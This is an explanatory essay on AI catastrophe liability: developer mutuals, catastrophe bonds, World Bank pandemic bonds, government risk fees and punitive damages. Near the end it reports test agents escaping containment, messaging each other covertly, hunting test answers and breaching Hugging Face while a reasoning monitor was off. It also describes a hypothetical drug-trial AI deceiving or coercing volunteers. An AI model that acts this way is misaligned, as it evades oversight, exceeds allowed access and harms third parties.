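Developers already share the risk to their industry's reputation, but that may not slow them down. In a model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, and racing at least gives them a chance to win. Shared liability differs in that a company could escape future bills by leaving the industry. In the same model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly can lead its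 rivals to slow down too. A mutual could make such a commitment easier to believe by withdrawing cover from members who broke its rules.

### Careful firms and careless ones

Under either scheme, a developer could follow every rule and still pay for a rival's accident. Friedman replies that basing each developer's share on its riskiness would reduce the compliant developer's bill, and that without the scheme the public would bear the loss. He adds that if shared liability tempted a developer to take more risks, its rivals would have more reason to restrain it.

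If rivals pay only once A's own resources are exhausted, A has no new reason to be careless, because an accident still costs it everything. If they instead began to pay once damages passed $10 billion, A would have less reason to be careful, because the precaution would save it only $50 million a year instead of $100 million. To address this, Friedman would treat the rivals' payments as loans that A must repay, or deny A government grants and legal protections afterwards. Loans would restore the incentive only if A survived and earned enough to repay them.

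The risk-based formula helps B only if it measures how careful each developer is. With Friedman's suggested inputs, the result would probably be closer to the revenue column, where the safest developer pays half.

### Collusion, entrants and competition law

Rivals that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices and release dates. A single agreement may even improve safety and limit competition. If five developers agreed to test every model for six months before releasing it, the public might be safer, but customers would have to keep paying for older models.

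American courts often judge cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass this test, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Trout expects an insurance mandate to similarly protect members' cooperation on safety. Any exemption should be narrow, covering tests, audits and incident reports but leaving agreements on prices or customers illegal.

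Members might also agree to keep incidents quiet. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that the companies suddenly settled under pressure from other reactor owners, who feared more bad publicity. Developers with a shared reputation could have the same reason to suppress an incident report, so a mutual should have to send its findings to the government.

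If a mutual sold the only insurance that satisfied a legal mandate, it could shut out its members' new competitors by rejecting them. The Cato Institute (2026) describes similar power in the private regulators of American securities firms, which can investigate their members, fine them and exclude them from the market. Trout's 2025 replies to critics cover pricing, lobbying and the danger of displacing public regulation, but not the exclusion of new competitors. Friedman's essay does not answer this objection either. Under his scheme, a startup would not need its rivals' approval, but it would take on a share of the liability for the largest developers' accidents as soon as it became a frontier developer.

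Government supervision could limit both problems. A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, would create a self-regulatory body with compulsory membership and a federal agency able to veto its decisions. The agency could also hear appeals from companies that a mutual refused to insure. Part of this structure already exists. According to Lawfare, every major developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members but has no legal authority over them.

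### When every member is weaker at once

A disaster at one developer would also damage the others, which both schemes rely on to help pay for it. Investors might sell shares in every developer, customers might stop using AI and regulators might halt releases. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe could set off a wider market crash, which would hurt insurers through their investments even if they had sold no AI cover.

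In the example, suppose that B could normally raise $80 billion, C $20 billion, D $10 billion and E $5 billion, and that the accident halves all four amounts. The table shows how much of the $40 billion the rivals would pay victims if none of them had to cover another's unpaid share.

| Sharing rule | Before the fall in value | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $35 billion | $27.5 billion |
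| By AI revenue | $40 billion | $37.5 billion |
| By riskiness | $27 billion | $19.5 billion |

The riskiness rule best rewards care, but victims receive the least under it here because the riskiest rivals are also the poorest. If the law made the remaining rivals cover any unpaid share, victims would receive the full $40 billion, but the bill for B, the safest of the four rivals, would rise from $4 billion to at least $22.5 billion under this rule. D and E would fail, leaving the industry with two of its five developers after one accident.

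Friedman's essay does not answer this objection. A trigger that spared the responsible developer would not help, because its weakened rivals would then have to pay more. A mutual could more reliably pay claims from premiums it had already collected, if it had invested them outside the technology industry. Once those reserves ran out, it would have to bill its members after the accident and would face the same shortage of money. Trout and colleagues therefore propose that catastrophe bonds and the government provide part of the cover.

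## Catastrophe bonds for AI disasters

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up their money before any accident, so victims would not depend for compensation on rival developers whose shares were falling. Insurers mostly use these bonds to cover storms and earthquakes. A $1 billion bond for a frontier developer would work as follows.

1. The developer sets up a special company that does nothing except run the bond.
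2. Investors pay the company $1 billion, which it keeps in safe assets such as government bonds.
3. The developer makes a regular payment, much like an insurance premium. The company passes this on to the investors, along with the interest on the safe assets.
4. If a defined event, the trigger, occurs before the bond ends, the company releases some or all of the $1 billion to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money.
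5. If the trigger never occurs, the investors get their $1 billion back, typically after a few years.

### Full collateral and its price

The special company holds the full amount it could have to pay. An insurer might fail after a catastrophe, and a developer might spend its cash or go bankrupt, but the $1 billion would still be available.

Full collateral also makes the cover expensive. Suppose ten firms each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, and the risks are unrelated. An insurer with $2 billion could cover all ten, because the chance of three or more losses in one year is only about 1 in 9,000. Ten catastrophe bonds would tie up $10 billion, and investors expect a return for risking all of it. Trout and colleagues attribute the bonds' high price to full collateral, and estimate that the bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

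Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would use up the developer's whole $1 billion bond. Investors would lose $10 million a year on average. If they ask for four times that, the developer pays $40 million a year above the return on the collateral. Over three years it would pay $120 million, and there is a 97% chance that the investors would lose nothing.

The multiple is the ratio of this payment to the expected loss. It averaged 2.29 for bonds sold in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). At that multiple the developer would pay about $23 million a year, but investors usually ask for more when a risk is new to them.

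### The proposal for AI

Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a frontier developer's licence. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of four to six, and calculate a yearly payment of 10% to 14% of the cover. Their formula adds the expected loss a second time. Under Artemis's definition of the multiple, the same assumptions give 8% to 12%.

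Both ranges are above the 6% to 10% that insurers mentioned to Trout for AI catastrophe policies, so the bonds probably wouldn't be cheaper than insurance. Their advantage would be raising money from investors when insurers will not risk any more of their own.

Reti and Weil calculate that the market would start with $350 million to $500 million of collateral if five developers each paid $10 million a year. If the five shared one pool, a single accident could use up everyone's cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. A requirement of $20 billion for each of five developers would total $100 billion, more than all the catastrophe bonds in existence, which Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* put at $67.6 billion in late November 2026.

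Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk (AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*), and a licence condition of this kind would probably bring it customers.

### Choosing the trigger

| Trigger | The company releases the money when | Advantage | Weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual losses | Courts award damages against the developer above a set sum | The payment follows the harm | Trials may take years |
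| Industry losses | AI losses across all developers pass a set sum | Nobody has to decide which developer was responsible | One developer's care makes little difference |
| Measured event | An instrument or auditor records something specific, such as a model gaining resources on its own | Victims could be paid quickly | The event may not match the harm |

By value, 81% of the bonds sold in the second quarter of 2026 had triggers based on actual losses, 15% on industry losses and about 3% on a measured event.

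An industry trigger weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. If five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, a developer that halves its own risk lowers the chance of a payout by only about a tenth.

The difficulty with tying payment to a measured event is basis risk, the chance that the payment will not match the loss. Suppose a bond pays $1 billion if a developer's service goes down for 24 hours. A 20-hour outage that costs businesses $800 million would trigger no payment, while a 30-hour outage over a quiet weekend might trigger the full $1 billion for $100 million of harm. If the developer could keep the surplus, it would profit from its own failure, so the money ought to go into a trust for victims.

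Leung and colleagues argue that AI catastrophe bonds have not appeared because nobody has found a measured event that the market accepts as a trigger for payment. That can't be the whole explanation, since most catastrophe bonds don't use one. Those bonds mostly cover an insurer's claims for storm damage, which adjusters can add up without deciding who was at fault. An AI developer's losses, however, depend on court rulings, and a three-year bond might expire before the trial ends.

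Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers. A measured event would put the money in escrow, and a court would later confirm that the developer was liable. The money is already held securely, so escrow would mainly stop investors from taking it back before the court ruled, and victims would still have to wait for the ruling.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank designed its pandemic bonds to get money quickly to poor countries, after an Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. It sold $320 million of them in two classes in June 2017, on terms listed in a press release (World Bank 2017). The safer class, of $225 million, covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid investors 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. The riskier class, of $95 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and paid 11.1 points above the benchmark.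 Similar contracts with reinsurers added $105 million of cover.

The Ebola trigger required at least 20 deaths in each of two countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). An outbreak that began in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it did not spread enough to meet the conditions, so the bonds paid nothing. The World Bank had to use a separate cash fund instead.

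For COVID-19, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists conditions that included

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries; and
- exponential growth in cases in the borrowing countries.

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The firm that checked the trigger needed two weeks of data to confirm the outbreak's growth, and did not report that every condition had been met until 16 April. By then almost 150,000 people had died worldwide. The World Bank divided the money among 64 countries on 27 April and finished sending it on 30 September.

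Holders of the riskier class lost their whole $95 million, while holders of the safer class lost $37.5 million because the contract capped their loss from a coronavirus at a sixth of their investment. The total payout, including the reinsurers' share, was $195.84 million, less than half of the $425 million of cover. Donor governments had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

In the bonds' defence, the World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the trigger was met, so for them the money was not as late as it seems from the global death toll. It nevertheless let the scheme lapse in July 2020. In *The devil's in the detail*, Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed the scheme and three other ways of financing disease response, and concluded that design flaws had kept them from delivering what their backers promised.

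Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Insurance Journal that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. A narrow trigger lowers the price. In the $1 billion example, a trigger that missed half of all disasters would cut the developer's payment from $40 million a year to $20 million. A developer that had to hold a bond to keep its licence would want the narrowest trigger it could get, and investors would have no reason to object. The regulator would therefore have to set the trigger as well as the amount.

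### The nearest existing market

Some catastrophe bonds already cover losses from cyberattacks and computer failures. Excluding private deals, the rating agency AM Best counted $1.235 billion of them at the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier (Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*). The 2025 total is about 2% of all catastrophe bonds.

Investors charge much more for them than for storm bonds. The insurer Beazley's latest issue had multiples of 5.1 to 8.5, compared with an average of 2.97 for property bonds in 2025. At Beazley's multiples, the developer in the example would pay $51 million to $85 million a year. But the price is falling. Beazley's 2024 bonds had multiples above 10, and AM Best thinks one reason for the drop may be that issuers have told investors more about what they insure and how they model it.

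Only one cyber bond had been issued in 2026 by September, to renew one that pays after a cloud computing outage, according to Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). An executive at CyberCube, which models cyber risk, said few insurers needed bonds because ordinary reinsurance had become cheap, although investors wanted to buy more.

Investors will also cover deliberate attacks. In 2026 the insurer AXA XL sold $67.5 million of bonds that protect it against losses from terrorism in the United States. Artemis reports that the bonds pay investors 6% for an expected loss of 2.16%. That is about 2.8 times the expected loss, close to the multiple for storm cover. The sale relied on an established model of terrorism risk, and nobody has a comparable model for frontier AI.

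### What a bond's price would reveal

Reti and Weil expect investors to judge each developer's safety for themselves, and the price of its bonds to make their judgement public. Pandemic bond prices offer some support for this. The riskier class was trading at 60 to 70 cents on the dollar in late February 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). On 11 March, Insurance Journal (2020) reported quotes below 10 cents, so investors were nearly certain of a payout five weeks before the official finding.

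Those investors could read public counts of cases and deaths, but a frontier developer knows far more than any investor about its unreleased models, its security and its failed tests. Trout and colleagues therefore doubt that bond prices would reveal much, and argue that someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. Reti and Weil would require developers to publish measures of their risk and accept outside audits. That would help, as the fall in cyber prices suggests, but much of the objection would remain because the price would then depend on how good the audits were.

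A catastrophe bond's price also reflects things other than risk. New bonds were priced at an average of 4.82 times their expected loss in the second quarter of 2023 and 2.29 times three years later. At those multiples, a $1 billion bond with an unchanged expected loss of 1% a year would have cost $48 million a year in 2023 and $23 million in 2026. Using the price as a measure of risk would have wrongly suggested that the risk had halved.

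Investors would probably charge extra because an AI disaster, unlike most storms, would also hurt their other investments. In 2020, some buyers of the pandemic bonds lost money on both the bonds and their other investments. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, though this would also cost money.

If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take it as a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might instead have stayed away because they did not trust the trigger or could not understand the product.

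Even if investors were perfectly informed, the price of a catastrophe bond would not reflect how bad a disaster could get. Investors in a $1 billion bond lose the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $2 trillion, so they have no reason to estimate which is more likely if the bond is triggered.

### Rewarding improvements during the bond's term

Suppose the developer sells its $1 billion bond for three years at a fixed $40 million a year, and the next day adopts a precaution that halves the risk. It still pays $120 million in total. If it had adopted the precaution before the sale and investors had recognised the improvement, it would have paid $60 million. The bond's market price might rise, but the developer would gain nothing until it sold another bond. A developer that trained a much more dangerous model halfway through the term would likewise pay nothing extra. The advantage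 of a fixed term is that investors cannot withdraw the cover after a scare, whereas an insurer can at the end of a year.

A storm bond sold in North Carolina in 2025 comes closest to rewarding prevention during its term. If storm losses stay low, investors in the $600 million bond must pay a small sum into an account for helping homeowners strengthen their roofs (Hintze 2025, *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds*). The payment depends on losses, not on whether anyone has improved a roof, so this is a poor model for AI.

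Reti and Weil would instead add a surcharge that rises and falls with a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) also proposes payments that change with the risk. If the index tracked the danger accurately, the developer in the example would start saving $20 million a year as soon as it adopted the precaution. But the people who compiled the index, rather than the market, would then set that part of the price. Reti and Weil liken the index to a credit rating and suggest that an industry consortium might run it. If developers controlled the consortium, it would have the same conflict of interest that Weil sees in auditors paid by developers.

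The saving would also be small compared with the cost of serious precautions. With a $1 billion bond and a perfect index, the $300 million precaution in the earlier worked example would save the developer only about $120 million a year, so the developer would still decline to take it. The developer would need about $10 billion of bonds at the same multiple before the precaution paid for itself, which is twice the largest size Reti and Weil expect the whole market to reach within years.

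## Losses too large to insure

Investors, insurers and rival developers might together put up tens of billions of dollars against an AI accident. The worst accidents could cost trillions.

### What makes a risk insurable

Trout lists the conditions that make a risk easier to insure, drawing on a guide for US insurance regulators. An insurer wants many customers whose losses are independent of one another. The losses should be accidental, with a clear time, place, cause and amount. The insurer should be able to calculate the odds, and customers should be able to afford the premium.

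An insurer can predict its total claims when its customers' losses are independent. Suppose it covers 10,000 drivers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10,000 claim. It expects to pay $1 million a year and will almost never pay more than $1.4 million. Now suppose it instead covers 10,000 businesses that use the same AI model, and there is a 1% yearly chance that a defect in the model costs all of them $10,000 each. The insurer still pays an average of $1 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a year when the defect occurs. Covering more businesses that use the model would increase that loss.

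An extreme AI accident meets hardly any of Trout's conditions. Only a few developers build frontier models, and thousands of businesses rely on the same ones. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. Criminals might cause the harm on purpose, and stolen copies of a model could keep causing it for years.

Insurers can work around some of these problems. As Weil points out, they covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses. They can do this because a policy limit caps their losses. Thinking about the danger beforehand also helps. Trout found that life insurers, who had modelled pandemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well. Property insurers lost heavily on policies that replace a closed business's income, partly because courts rejected their view that the policies excluded pandemics.

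Some losses are too large for private insurers to cover, however well they can predict them. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost up to about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. For comparison, they put the cost of the September 11, 2001 attacks to the United States at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars.

COVID-19 cost far more. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the American loss at $16 trillion. Their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* attributes $7.6 trillion of that to lost output, and most of the rest was the value of lost life and health. IFP's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) repeated the estimate with later data. It found less economic damage and more harm to mental health, but the total was again about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion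 to $22 trillion.

All US property and casualty insurers together had $1.30 trillion of surplus in mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). The pandemic cost about twelve times that, and insurers also need the surplus to cover storms and car crashes. A court would not award damages for every kind of loss in the $16 trillion, but the deaths alone, at IFP's lowest estimate of $3.3 trillion, come to two and a half times the surplus.

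### The insurer's own limit

An insurer facing such a loss is judgment-proof, like the developer. Suppose an insurer with $50 billion of capital promises to pay whatever a developer owes, and each year there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe.

| | Expected harm a year | Insurer's expected claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion accident | $100 million | $100 million |
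| $2 trillion catastrophe | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Total | $2.1 billion | $150 million |

A fair premium would be $150 million a year, or 7% of the expected harm. Halving the chance of the smaller accident would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year and cut the developer's premium by the same amount. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year but cut the premium by only $25 million.

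### A government fee for the risk

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against disasters. Any developer that trained a sufficiently large model would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations adjusted for how efficiently developers can now use them. The adjustment would help keep the scale current as training methods improve.

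A government agency would put a dollar value on each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts would supply the probabilities. Suppose the developer in the example trains one model a year, and the experts estimate a 0.1% chance of the $2 trillion catastrophe, so the fee for that risk is $2 billion. If the developer halves the chance and the experts recognise the reduction, it saves $1 billion instead of $25 million. The fee works as a tax on risk, so it can deter the developer even if the government could never pay for the disaster.

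The developers' own staff would be among the experts, because they know things about their models that outsiders don't. But nobody can check an estimate of a catastrophe that has not happened. Trout would therefore pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. (Respondents also earn something for accurate predictions.)

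Suppose experts are asked whether the yearly chance of a certain disaster is above 0.1%. Half say yes, and each of them predicts that 50% of the experts will say yes. The other half say no, and each predicts that 18% will say yes.

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 30% | ln(50/30) = 0.51 |
| No | 50% | 64% | ln(50/64) = −0.25 |

(The method uses geometric averages, which is why the two predictions do not add up to 100%.)

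The experts who said no would have scored higher by saying yes, but they could not have known that. Someone who believes that only 18% will say yes expects "yes" to score about −0.18 and "no" about 0.09. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so each expert expects their own honest answer to be more common than the others predict.

This holds only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest and have nothing else to gain by lying. A developer that could save $1 billion by understating the risk would have a strong reason to lie. Trout suggests paying much larger rewards for honest answers, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Ignoring them would discard the inside knowledge that the survey was meant to collect, and each developer would still have a reason to exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models. Trout also proposes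 ensuring that independent experts heavily outnumber developers, fining anyone who colludes and rewarding whistleblowers.

The method also cannot settle honest disagreement. Suppose three experts put the chance of the $2 trillion catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.01% and 1%. The fee would be $200 million based on the median estimate, but $6.7 billion based on the average. All three experts may be sincere, and nothing in the scoring shows which is right. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

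Some of the money would go back to developers as matching funds for safety research, with larger matches for projects that several of them support. To set a project's total funding, the formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If one developer gave $5 million, the government would add nothing. A developer could get the full match by disguising its gift as five separate ones, so the scheme would need checks against fraud.

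### Damages for a near miss

If a smaller accident revealed a danger of catastrophe, Weil would have courts make the developer pay compensation for the actual harm, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it struggles to find volunteers, deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and it could have failed in a much worse way.

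The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the ordinary harm expected from the developer's conduct. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's kind of injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all the ordinary harm.

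Suppose releasing the drug-trial system carried a 0.1% chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe, so the expected catastrophic harm, N, is $2 billion. The expected ordinary harm was $50 million, and one patient lost $1 million. If that patient's injury was as closely tied to the catastrophe as the average injury, the punitive damages are $2 billion × 1/50 × 1 = $40 million. If it was twice as closely tied, they are $80 million, and if it was unrelated, they are zero.

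The award has to be larger if the smaller accident was itself unlikely. Suppose the system had only a one in ten chance of harming any patients, and it then did $50 million of harm. The expected ordinary harm was $5 million, so the formula awards the patients $20 billion in total. That is the right amount for deterrence, because nine times out of ten the developer would have paid nothing. However, Weil also suggests that courts could estimate C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has actually done. That would reduce the total award to $2 billion and the developer's expected payment to $200 million, a tenth of the danger it created.

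The damages depend on the estimated probability of catastrophe. Weil would have expert witnesses use tests of the model to estimate whether it could cause each kind of catastrophe and whether it would. Jurors would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known before the accident. Weil imagines a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction, whose developer would owe a millionth of the value of everyone's lives. At $10 million per life, 8 billion lives give damages of $80 billion. If the jury preferred an expert who estimated the chance at one in 100 million, the damages would be $800 million. No jury could tell those two probabilities apart by common sense. An $80 billion award would also bankrupt many developers, who would again be unable to pay for the full risk.

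Trout expects courts' estimates to be erratic and suspects that developers would rather spend money on lawyers than on safety. Trout also warns that large punitive awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the patient's award in the example would be forty times the compensation. Such awards would also make insurers more reluctant to cover developers at all.

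A developer could not reduce its expected punitive damages by having fewer small accidents, because the formula divides by the expected ordinary harm. But if it eliminated small accidents entirely, it would pay nothing, even if the danger of catastrophe remained. The approach therefore does little to prevent a disaster that isn't preceded by smaller accidents.

### A public backstop

After September 11, 2001, businesses that could still get cover often paid far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of large attacks with insurers.

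Under the programme, each insurer first pays an amount equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums on the types of policy the Act covers, and then 20% of anything above that, according to NAIC, which represents state insurance regulators. An insurer with $5 billion of such premiums and $3 billion of terrorism claims would pay the first $1 billion and $400 million of the rest, and the government would pay the other $1.6 billion. The programme pays only when the industry's losses pass $200 million, and it stops at $100 billion a year. A loss on the scale of COVID-19 would be 160 times that cap.

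Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the government can recover some of its money after an attack through a surcharge on commercial policies. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Congress has shown little interest in charging for it. A House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would, among other things, have ordered a study of an annual fee, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. The full House then voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to renew the programme, APPA reports. But Congress has made insurers bear more of the loss over time. The amount each insurer must pay before the government contributes rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2020, according to GAO.

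The government charged reactor owners for the cover it provided under the Price-Anderson Act, and Trout and colleagues report that it has made a modest profit. But it set the fee by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed rate, so running a reactor more safely did not lower the fee.

The type of charge matters. In the earlier worked example, a developer with $20 billion had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. If the government agreed to pay all losses above $20 billion, its expected cost would be $800 million a year.

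| What the government charges | Yearly charge | Saving on the charge from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A flat fee | $800 million | Nothing |
| A fee that follows the risk | $800 million | $400 million |

The precaution also reduces the developer's own expected losses by $100 million. Including that saving, the developer takes the precaution only if the fee rises and falls with the risk, as the payment did under Voeneky and Schmidt's formula.

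Free cover could also make a rich developer less careful. A developer with $200 billion of its own and no backstop would save $500 million a year by taking the precaution, so it would take it. If the government covered all losses above $20 billion, free or for a flat fee, the developer would save only $100 million and would decline. Trout replies to critics of backstops that governments already rescue victims and important industries after disasters, whether or not they have promised to. That is a good argument for charging developers in advance, but it doesn't help a government find the right price.

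### Whether ordinary precautions prevent catastrophes

Weil cites a breach in July 2026 to support the claim that ordinary precautions also prevent some catastrophes. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that the company calls a "warning shot". It happened during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, running as many separate agents that were not supposed to communicate. The agents used an internal software store to post messages to each other, shared ways of reaching the internet, and went looking for answers to their test questions.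 Many were stuck on questions that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents took control of a Hugging Face server and obtained passwords and some private data.

The breach supports Weil's argument about containment and monitoring. OpenAI found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but the system was not running on those tests. An insurer that had to pay Hugging Face's claim would want it switched on, as would anyone worried about a model escaping human control.

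But OpenAI already had good safeguards on the products it sold and had not applied them to the internal test. When it later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Most claims against a developer come from its customers or from people its customers harm, so an insurer that chose what to inspect based on where claims come from would probably have looked at ChatGPT first. Weil's insurer would have to inspect unreleased models as closely as the ones on sale.

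The two kinds of risk also differ when a precaution is expensive. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it says caused significant cost and delay. An insurer whose liability was capped at $2 billion would have had little reason to demand either measure.

Other precautions reduce ordinary claims but not the risk of catastrophe. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature. The company says they cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. More accurate answers would prevent that kind of loss, but they would not stop a model from escaping its test environment.

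Trout and colleagues provide some evidence that AI can become safer in ordinary use while the worst case gets worse. They estimate, from data they call noisy, that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The danger grew because models became more capable, not because safety measures failed, but an insurer that looked only at the claims rate would have concluded that the risk was falling.

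### When nobody is left to pay

Human extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no developer to sue. A lesser disaster could also make liability unenforceable if courts could no longer enforce their judgments. Insurance, bonds and capital would be worthless in either case. Developers know this in advance, so the prospect of liability for such a disaster gives them no reason to prevent it. A government fee, or punitive damages after a near miss, could still deter them because they would pay while courts and banks were working.

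Direct regulation is the usual proposal for losses too large to insure, because a regulator can punish a missing precaution without waiting for an accident. Suppose a developer could save $300 million by leaving out a containment measure. A $1 billion fine with a 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, since the expected fine is $500 million, and the developer could pay the fine. Neither Weil nor Trout expects payments to replace regulation entirely.

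Scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem. Weil's argument is strongest where regulators don't know which precautions work, since a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out. It is weakest for extinction, because the developer would never pay.

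A regulator would also have to act early enough. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, but this would not have covered the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The draft SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they would have a better chance of catching a danger that appears during testing.
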